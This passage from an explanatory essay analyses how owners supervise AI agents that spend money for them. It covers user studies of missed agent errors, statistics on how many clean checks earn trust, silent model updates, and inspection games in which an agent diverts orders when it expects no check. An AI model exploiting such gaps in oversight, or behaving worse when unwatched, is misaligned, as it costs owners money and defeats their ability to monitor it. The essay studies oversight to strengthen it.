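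Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. The better one had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". The recruiters may have reacted to the words rather than the numbers. He would like to see someone repeat the experiment and vary the wording separately from the AI's accuracy. He guesses that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would disappear, but thinks the difference in the time they spent is more likely to remain.

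### What people miss while checking

Dell'Acqua told the recruiters how often their AI was right. Most people don't have that figure for the agent they supervise, and two groups of researchers studied how people supervise an agent without it.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent browses the web for the user and lists its steps.

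In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online shopping cart, listing a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and calculating what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants working with the agent got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes wrong in five of ten, and the aquarium savings wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

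The second study tested three ways of summarizing a finished task. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the requirements met and assumptions made. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summary types. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

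In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the standard one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size.

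The published averages also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one. On a seven-point scale, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 with the old display to 4.8 with the new one, while their confidence in the correct answers they accepted fell from 5.1 to 4.7. Doubt about an accepted answer therefore gave some warning that it might be wrong with the old display, but not with the new one.

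In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic skill in Python programming six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. The researchers planted a defect that automatic checks flagged in two others, and a silent defect that passed those checks in the remaining two. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

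Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the required check, though often it was the wrong thing, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they didn't see what it meant.

In one task, which resembles checking a card statement, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants solved 75% of cases with this defect, compared with 8% of cases with the hardest defect.

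Finding a defect took time and skill. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks when they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference, so the experienced users in Anthropic's data may be no better than the newcomers at spotting errors.

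In 34 of the 43 cases where participants left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Dissanayake and colleagues interpret this as a gap between feeling vigilant and being vigilant. The gap may be smaller than this figure suggests, because anyone's confidence looks misplaced if we count only the failures. The 43 cases were a fifth of the 214 tasks with a known outcome. If most of the others ended well, someone who felt fairly sure every time was right about four times out of five. A rationally inattentive owner is also equally confident about the good and bad purchases they let through, because they have decided that telling them apart isn't worth the attention.

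### Rational inattention or complacency

Someone who approves a command without reading it may have judged that reading it isn't worth the time, or may have stopped thinking about it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* leans towards the first explanation. Its chapter on review describes skimming as a rational response, even for a careful person, when the harm from a missed defect feels remote.

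Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, favor the second, which psychologists call complacency. They argue that a stream of approval requests wears people out until they stop paying attention, and that people tend to accept automated suggestions even when they are wrong. Long use of automation also erodes the skills a supervisor needs.

The two can be told apart by changing what a check is worth. Take the owner who stopped checking the improved agent because a $4 check saves only $2 on average. A rational owner would start again after any of these changes:

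- An uncaught divergence now loses $1,000 instead of $200, so a check saves $10.
- A check now costs $1 instead of $4, which is less than the $2 it saves.
- The agent now diverges in 5% of purchases, so a check again saves $10.

A complacent owner would go on approving in all three cases. But as Lijo points out, a person who trusts the AI too much and a well-informed person with little at stake will both check very little. To tell them apart, an experiment has to vary the stakes or tell people the error rate.

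Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the stakes in 2023 and found, according to Lijo's summary, that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. Before their main study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who reported checking less when a task mattered little or they were short of time. One of the 36 programmers later said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and so hadn't seemed worth more effort.

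The difference between plans and permission requests in Anthropic's data is consistent with this. A plan affects many later actions, so a minute reading it is more useful than a minute reading one command. But users may also reject more plans because plans are more often wrong, or more a matter of taste.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that people engaged more when checking took less effort. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews studies of people using AI advice, reports that features that make checking easier, such as links to sources, have the more reliable effects, while explanations can backfire because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge. In one of these studies, people who received explanations asked fewer follow-up questions and relied more on wrong answers.

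The new display for Magentic-UI is a partial exception. It made errors quicker to find, which should leave fewer undetected under the steady-search model. Instead, participants finished a little sooner and missed just as many errors. With only 24 wrong answers per display, though, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest improvement.

Approving each step also takes more attention as tasks get longer, and people do it less. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The drop is consistent with people checking less when checking takes more attention, although complex tasks also leave more room for error.

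The recruiters' extra time with the weaker AI is consistent with a rational response to its higher error rate, if the wording didn't cause it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed their participants the results of the first three tasks before the next three, so people who had missed a defect learned about it. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before but aimed them better. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

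**Repetition.** The strongest sign of complacency would be people checking less when nothing else has changed. Anthropic's testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 requests, which seems to show this, though some of the fall is what a sensible learner would do. Someone who starts with no idea how often requests are dangerous and then sees 50 harmless ones should put the chance that the next is dangerous at about 1 in 52. That is just below the purchasing owner's 2% threshold for checking.

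Participants' behavior after a visible failure in the programming study is harder to defend. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. By the same reasoning, one success after one failure should lower the estimated defect rate only from two thirds to a half, which is still a very good reason to check. This looks like complacency, but only six people had the correct task in between, and the tasks varied in difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

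So people check less when there is less to gain from it, which supports the second step of the claim. They also seem to gradually check less for no good reason, at least over a long series of requests. The loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe could fit either explanation, because someone who has forgotten how to judge the work needs longer to check it, and may then rationally check less.

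A better agent may leave a complacent owner worse off, because the owner no longer picks the best way to check. Suppose the agent improves from five divergences per 100 purchases to three, and the owner becomes complacent and stops checking. The owner's monthly cost rises from $400 for checking to $600 in undetected losses.

### People whose agents spend money

Little of this evidence involves spending. The pizza order comes closest, but the participants in that study were not buying food for a family or keeping track of a bank balance. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its business customers, while finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most. The sample included agents that traded cryptocurrency for profit, which had one of the highest autonomy scores, 7.7 on a ten-point scale, but Anthropic could not tell whether any of the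 trades were real. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* notes that researchers have rarely studied how consumers check a company's AI advisor in real settings.

People might check an agent's purchases more or less than they check its code. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but there is no such quick test for a purchase like a flight, which should lead owners to check less. But a purchase has a price, and people may look harder at a $400 charge than at a command they don't fully understand.

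If owners behave like Claude Code's users, they will confirm nearly every order but object to a shopping list much more often. A shopping service could test this by recording how long customers look at each approval screen and how often they cancel, then comparing small orders with large ones before and after the agent improves. To measure how many errors customers miss, it would also have to insert a few wrong orders and cancel them before any money moved.

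## How owners judge an agent they rarely check

So far, the owner in the example has known the agent's divergence rate. Real owners have to estimate it, mostly by checking. A check therefore lets the owner both cancel a divergent purchase and learn a little more about the agent. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, separate this informational role of monitoring from its role in giving the agent a reason to behave well.

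An owner who stops checking an agent's purchases no longer catches divergences or learns how often they happen. Suppose the agent diverges in 1% of purchases and the owner rightly stops checking. If the rate later rises to 5%, checking is worthwhile again, but without checks the owner can't see that the rate has changed. *Dynamic Monitoring* (2026) describes the same problem for anyone who relies on a predictive algorithm to decide whom to monitor. They stop monitoring those who currently look safe, then fail to notice when conditions get worse.

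Owners learn some of what an agent does without checking. A household will notice that the wrong coffee came, though only after the money is spent. It may never notice that the agent passed over a cheaper flight, so checking is most informative about divergences that would otherwise stay hidden.

### How many clean checks earn trust

Suppose the owner fully checks *k* purchases chosen at random and finds nothing wrong. If the agent's divergence rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean record is

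(1 − *q*)^*k*

By the usual 95% standard, the owner can rule out any rate that would produce this record less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *q* gives the highest rate still in play:

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) ≈ 3/*k*

After 30 clean checks, the agent's divergence rate could still be as high as about 10%, and after 100 it could still be as high as 3%. The owner needs 149 clean checks, which cost $596, to show that the rate is below the 2% threshold. Those checks take about six weeks for an owner who checks every purchase and two and a half years for one who checks five a month. If an uncaught divergence lost $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold would be 0.2% and the owner would need about 1,500 clean checks.

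Lijo uses this rule to work out when an owner can stop checking. In the experiment with AI reviewers, the drafting model wrote 140 briefs without an error, which puts its error rate below 2.1%, well under the 4.5% at which a full check becomes worthwhile. The reviewers could therefore have skipped these drafts, and about 67 error-free briefs would have been enough to show this. Lijo concedes that counting each brief separately is generous, because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings and so were not fully independent. The rule also covers only the kind of work that the owner checked, so a hundred correct grocery orders are little evidence that an agent will book flights correctly.

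Good agents often fail this test. An agent that diverges in 1% of purchases has a 22% chance of getting through 149 checks without a divergence, and one that diverges in 0.5% has a 47% chance. After one divergence, the owner needs 236 checks in total with no second divergence.

An owner who only wants the lowest average cost can stop checking sooner. If the owner initially considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, the estimated rate after *k* clean checks is 1/(*k* + 2), which falls below 2% after 49 checks. At that point, not checking has the lower average cost, though the owner could easily be wrong about the agent.

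### When the agent changes

An agent's clean record may not hold after an update. Suppose an owner has come to trust an agent with a 1% divergence rate and has cut back to five random checks a month, and an update then raises the rate to 5%. About $1,000 a month is now at stake, and the five checks save $50 of it. Checking everything would cost $400.

The chance that five checks include at least one divergence is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The owner therefore waits 4.4 months on average to see a divergence, loses about $4,200 in the meantime, and would wait less with more checks.

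| Random checks a month | Cost a month | Chance of finding a divergence in a month | Average wait | Undetected loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 | 23% | 4.4 months | $4,200 |
| 10 | $40 | 40% | 2.5 months | $2,240 |
| 20 | $80 | 64% | 1.6 months | $1,250 |
| 50 | $200 | 92% | 1.1 months | $540 |

The first sign of a rise is also ambiguous, because at the old rate of 1%, five checks a month would find a divergence in about 5% of months. If the owner initially thought there was a 10% chance that the rate had risen to 5%, finding one divergence would raise that chance to 34% and the estimated divergence rate from 1.4% to 2.4%, which is just enough to justify checking everything. A month in which the checks find none would lower the chance only to 8%.

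An owner who knew the date of an update could check more purchases right after it. Forty-five checks would have a 90% chance of finding at least one divergence and would cost $180. But providers can change a model, its instructions or its filters without announcing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine companies that sell access to AI models disclose about such changes. Only two published a list of which dated version each general model name currently refers to. From May 2024, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while changing the model behind it several times. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in use was the one described in the company's safety documents. These services are for software developers, so a household with a shopping app depends on the app's maker to pass on whatever the provider discloses.

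*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests a silent change in the infrastructure, but a model's output also varies from one run to the next, and a small manual test can't show which was the cause.

An agent's divergence rate can rise without any update, for example because the owner starts asking for different things. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection, a set of methods for detecting a lasting shift in results as they arrive. This would help the purchasing owner combine evidence from several months instead of judging each month alone, although five checks a month provide little evidence.

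### Checking only what looks wrong

All of this assumes that the owner checks purchases at random. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), some users of generative AI said they verified a result when it looked suspicious. According to the survey, these users may skip verification when the only errors are hard for them to spot.

The same problem affects owners who choose sensibly which orders to check. Checking only the ten unusual orders, the best plan in the earlier example, provides no information about the 90 routine ones. If an update raises the divergence rate of routine orders from 0.5% to 5%, the monthly loss on them grows from $90 to $900, but the results of the checks don't change. An owner who judged the whole agent by the checked orders would instead overestimate its divergence rate, at 12% rather than 1.65%. Adding a few random checks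 of routine orders would help owners both notice such an update and estimate the agent's overall rate.

People seem to be bad at correcting for this. In a laboratory study by Esponda and Vespa (2015), *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, participants' own choices produced useful but skewed information. Anyone who understood the skew could easily have corrected for it, but essentially nobody did so optimally.

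### What too much trust costs

Lijo calculates how much an owner loses by holding a wrong belief about the divergence rate. The owner searches each order steadily and, with the right belief, would stop once the remaining chance of a divergence fell to *q*₀ = κ/(*L* − *r*). The owner instead believes the rate is *q*/*m*, so *m* = 3 means thinking the agent diverges a third as often as it does.

1. The best search lasts κ × ln(*q*/*q*₀), so the mistaken owner searches for κ × ln *m* less.
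2. The owner stops when the remaining chance seems to be *q*₀. It is really *m* times that, so undetected divergence per purchase rises from *q*₀ to *m* × *q*₀.
3. Each extra undetected divergence costs *L* − *r*, so together they cost κ(*m* − 1).
4. Subtracting the time saved gives a net loss of κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*).

In the purchasing example, κ is $1 and *q*₀ is 0.5%. If the agent diverges in 3% of purchases but the owner believes it diverges in 1%, the owner saves $1.10 of searching per purchase and loses another $2 to divergence, for a net loss of 90 cents. An owner who believes the rate is 9% spends an extra $1.10 on searching and prevents 67 cents of losses, for a net loss of 43 cents. A tenfold error costs 6.7κ if the owner trusts the agent too much and 1.4κ if the owner trusts it too little. When the owner trusts too much, the savings on searching grow only with the logarithm of *m*,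 while the losses to divergence grow in proportion to *m*. The losses stop growing once the owner stops searching altogether, which with the 3% agent costs $3.21 more per purchase than the best plan.

With the all-or-nothing $4 check, wrongly skipping a check and wrongly making one are closer in cost near the threshold. Treating a 3% agent as a 1% agent costs $2 per purchase, and so does the reverse mistake. Further from the threshold, skipping checks can be much more costly, because needless checking never wastes more than $4 per purchase and an unchecked bad agent can lose far more.

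Too little trust also tends to correct itself. A suspicious owner keeps checking, sees that the purchases are fine and relaxes, whereas a trusting owner has stopped making the checks that would reveal the mistake. But distrust may not correct itself if it leads the owner to stop using the agent. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) studies someone who learns about a rare bad outcome only by taking the risk. Under the best strategy, a person who keeps taking the risk forever ends up with the right estimate of the danger, and one who stops overestimates it. Likewise, an owner who cancels a good shopping agent after two early mistakes may never find out that it was good.

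### Reviewers with a false error rate

Lijo tested how too much trust affects AI reviewers by giving some of them a false error rate. Twelve of 40 drafts (30%) contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up at least one figure in every draft and caught every error. When Lijo told it the rate was 3% for the same drafts, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and averaged 7.2 fewer lookups per review than with the true rate. Nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%) went out with a wrong figure. By the times given in its instructions, the misled reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to errors.

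The reviewer corrected an error every time it opened a line that exposed one, so all of the harm came from not checking. Checking nothing was the right decision for anyone who believed the 3% figure, because that is below the break-even rate.

In another 40 reviews, Lijo added a warning to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Errors still reached 17.5% of the briefs. A reviewer who acted on the warning by allowing even a 6% chance that the true error rate was 30%, and otherwise believed 3%, should have expected about 4.6% and checked every line. Lijo cites research on AI code review in which removing misleading descriptions restored flaw detection where warnings had not.

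Each review ran in a separate session, so the reviewer could not learn from earlier drafts that errors were common. Owners who check at all can learn this, because at a 30% divergence rate, five random checks find at least one divergence 83% of the time. A mistake this large should therefore persist only if the owner checks almost nothing, whereas it is much easier to confuse a 1% rate with a 5% rate.

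### A machine that may never prove itself

A decision-maker can see the results of a great many cases and still not learn how good a machine's judgment is. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a person who supervises a machine over a long series of similar decisions, such as whether a patient needs a biopsy. The person has an opinion on each case and gets the machine's recommendation, but doesn't know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than their own. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right. Without one, the person doesn't find out, and their view of the machine doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

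A person who trusts the machine orders a biopsy only when it recommends one. Each correct recommendation raises that trust and each false alarm lowers it, but the needless biopsies the machine prevents don't raise it. If few patients need a biopsy, false alarms outweigh successes even when the machine is better than the person, and trust falls. The person then goes back to their own judgment and orders some biopsies that the machine advised against. Many of these show that the machine was right, so trust recovers and the cycle repeats forever.

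If most patients need a biopsy, a lucky run at the start can instead leave the person permanently convinced that the worse machine is better, because even that machine's successes outweigh its false alarms.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove formulas for where these failures begin. Suppose the better machine recommends a biopsy for 90% of the patients who need one and 10% of those who don't, while the worse machine does so for 70% and 30%. The person never settles on the better machine if 33% of patients or fewer need a biopsy, and may settle on the worse one if more than about 65% do. Between those figures, they eventually learn the truth about either machine. This holds as long as the person's view of the machine determines what they do when they disagree with it.

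Approving a purchase corresponds to ordering the biopsy. An owner who rejects a suggested purchase never learns whether it would have been a good one. If most of an agent's suggestions are worth buying, the owner risks settling on an agent that chooses worse than the owner would. The model may even understate this risk, because in it acting always reveals the truth, whereas a delivered item doesn't reveal what else was on offer.

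In the model, a person always learns the truth about the machine if they act only on their own judgment, record what the machine would have done, and compare the two whenever a result comes in. An owner could do this for a month before delegating, but they would have to do all the shopping themselves during that time. In ESMT Berlin's press release on the research, *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), Gurkan similarly recommends learning from the machine all the time instead of selectively.

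### Whether people learn when they do see results

The model is purely mathematical, and its decision-maker updates perfectly on whatever they see. Experiments suggest that people update in the right direction but too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who saw an AI succeed or fail revised their estimates of its accuracy by only about half as much as they should have. In the update example, an owner who revised by half as much would estimate 1.9% after the first divergence instead of 2.4%, which is just below the threshold, so they would go on as before.

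Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, had 1,565 people estimate the number of dots in pictures with help from an algorithm. In the main part of the study, the algorithm guessed far too low because it counted samples near the edges, where dots were sparse. Participants who saw the correct number after each of 16 rounds, much as an owner does after a full check, followed the algorithm less and made better estimates. Explaining how the algorithm worked also made people follow it less, but didn't improve their estimates. When the dots were spread evenly and the advice was good, people gave it more weight.

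Such feedback is rare in research on how people use AI. According to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), one survey of 124 studies of AI-assisted decisions found only six in which participants learned the outcomes. Some of the over-reliance reported in this research may therefore have occurred because participants had no way to find out how good the AI was. Owners who don't check their agent also lack this feedback, so the findings may still apply to them.

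AI agents also consider a partner's record when deciding how much to check it. In the games in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), agents paid a coin to verify a partner's answer and risked a fatal error if they didn't. They checked a partner that had always been right far less than one with no history, but a single early failure largely prevented this drop in checking. An early mistake therefore has some benefit, because it keeps the owner checking. If the agent makes the same mistake a year later, after the checks have stopped, the owner won't find out.

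### When a check is worth making for its information alone

An owner who checks nothing might think there is a 90% chance that the agent diverges in 1% of purchases and a 10% chance that it diverges in 5%. The average is 1.4%, at which a check costs $4 and prevents $2.80 of losses on average. The check is therefore worthwhile only if the information it provides is worth at least the remaining $1.20.

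There is a 1.4% chance that the check finds a divergence. If it does, the owner's estimate rises to about 2.4%, and checking each later purchase saves 86 cents on average. The expected value of the check's information is therefore 1.4% of 86 cents, or 1.2 cents, per later purchase. That covers the $1.20 if the owner will delegate at least 100 more purchases. With 1,000 more purchases, the information is worth $12. The real value is somewhat higher, since the owner would also learn from the later checks.

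Purchase volume matters here, although it had no effect on the 2% threshold, because a single check can guide every later purchase. An owner with more purchases therefore has more reason to sample them.

The information from a check is worth nothing if no result could change what the owner does. For example, an owner who is sure that the mistake rate cannot exceed 1.5% would still leave purchases unchecked, whatever a check found. The information is also worth little if the owner is about to drop the agent, or if mistakes soon show up without checking.

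Because agents change, an owner has to keep updating the information. While the rate is 1%, five checks a month cost $20 and prevent $10 of losses, so the owner pays a net $10 a month for information. After a jump to 5%, each month of earlier notice saves $600. If sampling lets the owner discover the jump two months earlier, it pays for itself as long as such jumps happen more than once every ten years. False alarms add to the cost because the owner has to make extra checks to find out that nothing has changed.

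In their model of inspections, Varas and colleagues find that reviews at fixed intervals work best when the owner mainly wants information, while random timing works best when the owner mainly wants to keep the agent honest. An owner whose agent makes only honest mistakes could therefore check on the same day each month, as long as each check covers a random sample of purchases.

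## How agents behave when they may be checked

Every calculation so far assumes that checking does not change how often the agent diverges. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an agent who diverts money for his own benefit will do it more often when he expects nobody to look. The owner can foresee this and check more, and the agent can foresee that in turn. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion and arms control among its uses.

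### The inspection game

Suppose the agent is an employee, and a supplier secretly pays him $20 for each order he places at a bad price. As before, such an order costs the owner $200 if nobody catches it, and a full check costs $4. An owner who checks a bad order cancels it, the supplier pays nothing, and the employee forfeits $80 of his bonus. The owner and the employee each decide without knowing what the other will do.

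Let *b* be the employee's gain from an uncaught diversion, *F* his loss if the owner catches him, and *p* the probability that the owner checks an order.

1. If the employee diverts an order, he gains *b* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *F* with probability *p*. On average he gains (1 − *p*)*b* − *pF*, compared with nothing for an honest order.
2. If the owner never checks, he diverts every order, and the owner should start checking. If the owner always checks, he diverts nothing, and the owner should stop. No fixed choice is stable.
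3. The only equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone, is for both to act at random. Each has to do so at a rate that leaves the other indifferent.
4. The employee is indifferent when his average gain is zero, which happens when *p* = *b*/(*b* + *F*). Here that is 20/100, so the owner checks 20% of orders.
5. The owner is indifferent when a check prevents as much loss as it costs. That happens when the employee diverts $4/$200, or 2%, of orders.

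The owner misses 80% of the diversions, so undetected diversion is 1.6% per purchase.

Suppose the firm switches to suppliers who will pay the employee no more than $5. The owner's checking rate falls to 5/85, or about 6%. The employee still diverts 2% of orders, because that rate depends only on the cost of a check and the loss it prevents. The share of orders diverted without detection rises to about 1.9%.

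The employee cheats just as often, even though he has less reason to. If the owner kept checking 20% of orders, the employee would stop diverting them. But then the owner would find nothing, so he would check less until diverting was worthwhile again. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only what the other side does. Likewise, cheaper checks would change only the employee's behavior. If a check cost $1 instead of $4, he would divert 0.5% of orders, and the owner would still check 20%.

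The owner gains nothing when the payment tempting the agent is $5 instead of $20. With the $20 payment, the owner spends 80 cents per purchase on checking and loses $3.20 to undetected diversion. With the $5 payment, the owner spends 24 cents and loses $3.76. The total is $4 in both cases, the same as the cost of checking every order.

Fewer honest mistakes may not help this owner either. Suppose the employee makes honest mistakes in 1% of orders, and the owner does not punish him for them. He can then divert only about another 1%, because checking every order becomes worthwhile once the total exceeds 2%. If training cuts his mistakes to 0.5%, he can divert about 1.5%, and the total stays at 2%. If his mistakes alone exceed 2%, he diverts nothing, because the owner checks every order anyway.

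### How people play it

To reach the equilibrium, the owner has to know what the supplier pays the employee and how much the employee minds losing his bonus. Even then, the owner does equally well by checking 10% of orders or 50%, so the owner has no reason to choose exactly 20%.

Rauhut and Junker tested the game on 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig (*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, 2009). In each of 30 rounds, half of them could steal from another participant, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to look and earned 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief was fined 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, potential thieves steal half the time whatever the fine, and inspectors look 83% of the time when the fine is 6 points and 20%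 of the time when it is 25.

Inspections fell when the fine was heavy, though by less than predicted, and people also stole less. With the light fine, inspectors checked less often than predicted and theft was above the predicted rate, while with the heavy fine they checked more often and theft was below it. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people only because they reason imperfectly about each other. Rauhut (2009) also reports in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn slowly in this game. A real owner might therefore keep checking for a while after the temptation has weakened, and diversion would fall in the meantime. The experiment tests this only indirectly, because it varied the fine and not the thief's gain.

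People who deal with each other repeatedly can also punish and reward each other, which the game does not allow. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015), in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, had pairs of participants play an employer and an employee over many rounds. If both had played each round as if it were the only one, employers should have inspected 75% of the time and employees should have shirked equally often. Employers inspected 70% of the time, but employees shirked only 46% of the time. Shirking fell to 29% when employers could sanction employees after an inspection, and to the same level when they could reward them instead. When employers could give rewards without inspecting first, it fell to 15%.

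That last figure depends on the employer being able to tell from their earnings whether the employee had worked, even in rounds without an inspection. Delegated purchases often lack this feature. An owner can reward an employee for the right printer arriving on time, but not for turning down a bribe the owner never heard about.

### What a binding promise changes

The owner does badly in the inspection game because the employee knows the owner will stop checking once checks find nothing. An owner who could promise to keep checking would do much better. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, analyzed an inspector who can announce the odds of an inspection in advance.

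Suppose the owner commits to checking each order with a probability slightly above 20%. The employee would now lose on average by diverting, so he stops. The checks cost the owner about 80 cents per purchase.

| Employee's gain and owner's position | Orders checked | Orders diverted | Undetected, per purchase | Owner's total cost, per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20, no commitment | 20% | 2% | 1.6% | $4.00 |
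| $5, no commitment | 6% | 2% | 1.9% | $4.00 |
| $20, commitment | just over 20% | 0% | 0% | $0.80 |
| $5, commitment | just over 6% | 0% | 0% | $0.24 |

The result for the claim reverses if the owner commits in advance to a rate of checking. When the employee's gain from diverting money falls from $20 to $5, the owner still checks less, but undetected diversion stays at zero and the owner keeps all the money saved on checking.

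A larger penalty would save the committed owner even more. This idea goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats a criminal as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. Catching people is expensive, while a fine costs little to raise, so a heavy fine can replace much of the detection. If the employee stood to lose $380 instead of $80, checking just over 5% of orders would deter him, at a cost of about 20 cents per purchase. As Rauhut and Junker point out, Becker's model takes the chance of detection as given. An owner who decides order by order whether to check would respond to the larger penalty by checking less, and the employee would go on diverting 2%.

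Penalties also have practical limits. An employee cannot forfeit more than the bonus he has, and an owner who mistakes an honest error for a diversion would punish the wrong person. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied Townsend's setting of costly income audits with limited penalties. They found that the best audits are generally random, because auditing every time deters more strongly than necessary.

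They also found that people found honest in an audit should be rewarded. In the purchasing example, suppose the employee gets $20 whenever a check finds nothing wrong with his order. If he diverts money, he now risks losing that reward as well as the $80, so the required checking rate falls from 20% to 20/120, or about 17%. The rewards average $3.33 per order. If the owner lowers the employee's basic pay by that amount, the employee earns the same as before for honest work, and the cost of checking falls from 80 to 67 cents per order.

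Random checks protect the owner less if their number is fixed and the employee can see them happen. If the owner randomly picks exactly 20 of the month's 100 orders in advance, the employee can count the checks and know after the twentieth that no more orders will be checked. On average almost four orders remain at that point, and diverting them all would cost the owner about $760. Von Stengel analyzes games in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits, and finds that if the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side behaves legally as long as any visits remain. The owner can avoid the problem by making a separate random draw for each order after the employee has placed it.

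### Why the promise is hard to keep

If the owner's promise to check orders deters the employee from diverting them, every check finds a good order. The owner spends $80 a month on checks and sees no benefit, so skipping them seems to save money without causing losses. If the employee expects the owner to skip them, he will divert orders, so announcing the checks achieves little by itself.

If the employee can see the checks, the owner has a reason to keep the promise. When the owner checks one order in five, the chance of 14 orders in a row without a check is about 4%, so at 100 orders a month the employee would begin to suspect within days that the checks had stopped. One undetected diversion loses $200, as much as the owner saves by skipping checks for two and a half months. If the employee cannot see the checks, the owner can break the promise unnoticed, and the employee has less reason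 to believe it.

The owner's promise to check is harder to keep when the employee has a good record, because checking a reliable employee catches fewer honest mistakes. If he makes such mistakes in 1.5% of orders, a $4 check prevents $3 of losses on average, so skipping it saves the owner only $1. If he makes almost none, skipping it saves nearly the full $4.

Software can reduce an owner's temptation to skip promised checks. A payment system could pick one order in five at random and hold it until someone has compared it with the original request. The owner could still approve held orders without reading them, but would have to decide to break the promise each time.

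*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) shows that committing in advance does not always help an enforcer. The value of commitment depends on how strongly each side responds to the other, and the enforcer sometimes does better by waiting to see how much people offend. The purchasing owner most obviously wastes money by checking an employee who would never take a bribe. If the employee makes honest mistakes in 1% of orders, 20 random checks a month cost $80 and prevent $40 of losses, so the owner loses $40 a month and deters no bribes.

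### Announced audits of Indonesian roads

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken tested whether announced audits reduce theft. Local teams in 608 villages on Java were about to surface dirt roads with public money, typically about $8,800 per village. Government auditors normally visited about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose subdistricts where every village would be told that auditors were certain to come. The villages learned this after the money was awarded but before construction began. The auditors would present their findings at an open village meeting.

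Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken measured the missing money by comparing the resulting estimate of each road's cost with what the village said it had spent. His team also built four short test roads to find out how much material disappears without theft.

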